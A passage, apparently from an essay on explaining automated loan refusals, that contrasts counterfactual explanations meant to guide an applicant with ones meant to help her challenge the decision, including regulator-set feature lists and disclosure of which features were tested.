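| Statement | With £2,000 more income and no other changes, you would be approved. | With an age of 36 and no other changes, you would have been approved. |
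| Features that may change | Those she has said she can change | Those the lender should not use, or should have to justify |
| What the lender must check | That she can make the change and that it makes repayment more likely | That the model really responds this way, and not only at one age |
| Time limit | A date until which the lender will honour it | Any deadline for complaints |

The lender would ask the applicant what she can do before choosing its advice, and would offer alternatives in case she cannot earn more. To help her challenge the decision, it would test changes to a published list of features, alone and in combination, even if the resulting counterfactuals were far from her actual data. A regulator could set that list so that the lender cannot leave out inconvenient features. The applicant should also be able to see the data on her file and run a few queries of her own on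 the model.

If a lender tests a list of changes and none would have reversed the refusal, its notice to the applicant should name the features it tested. She would then know, for example, that the lender had not tested her postcode.
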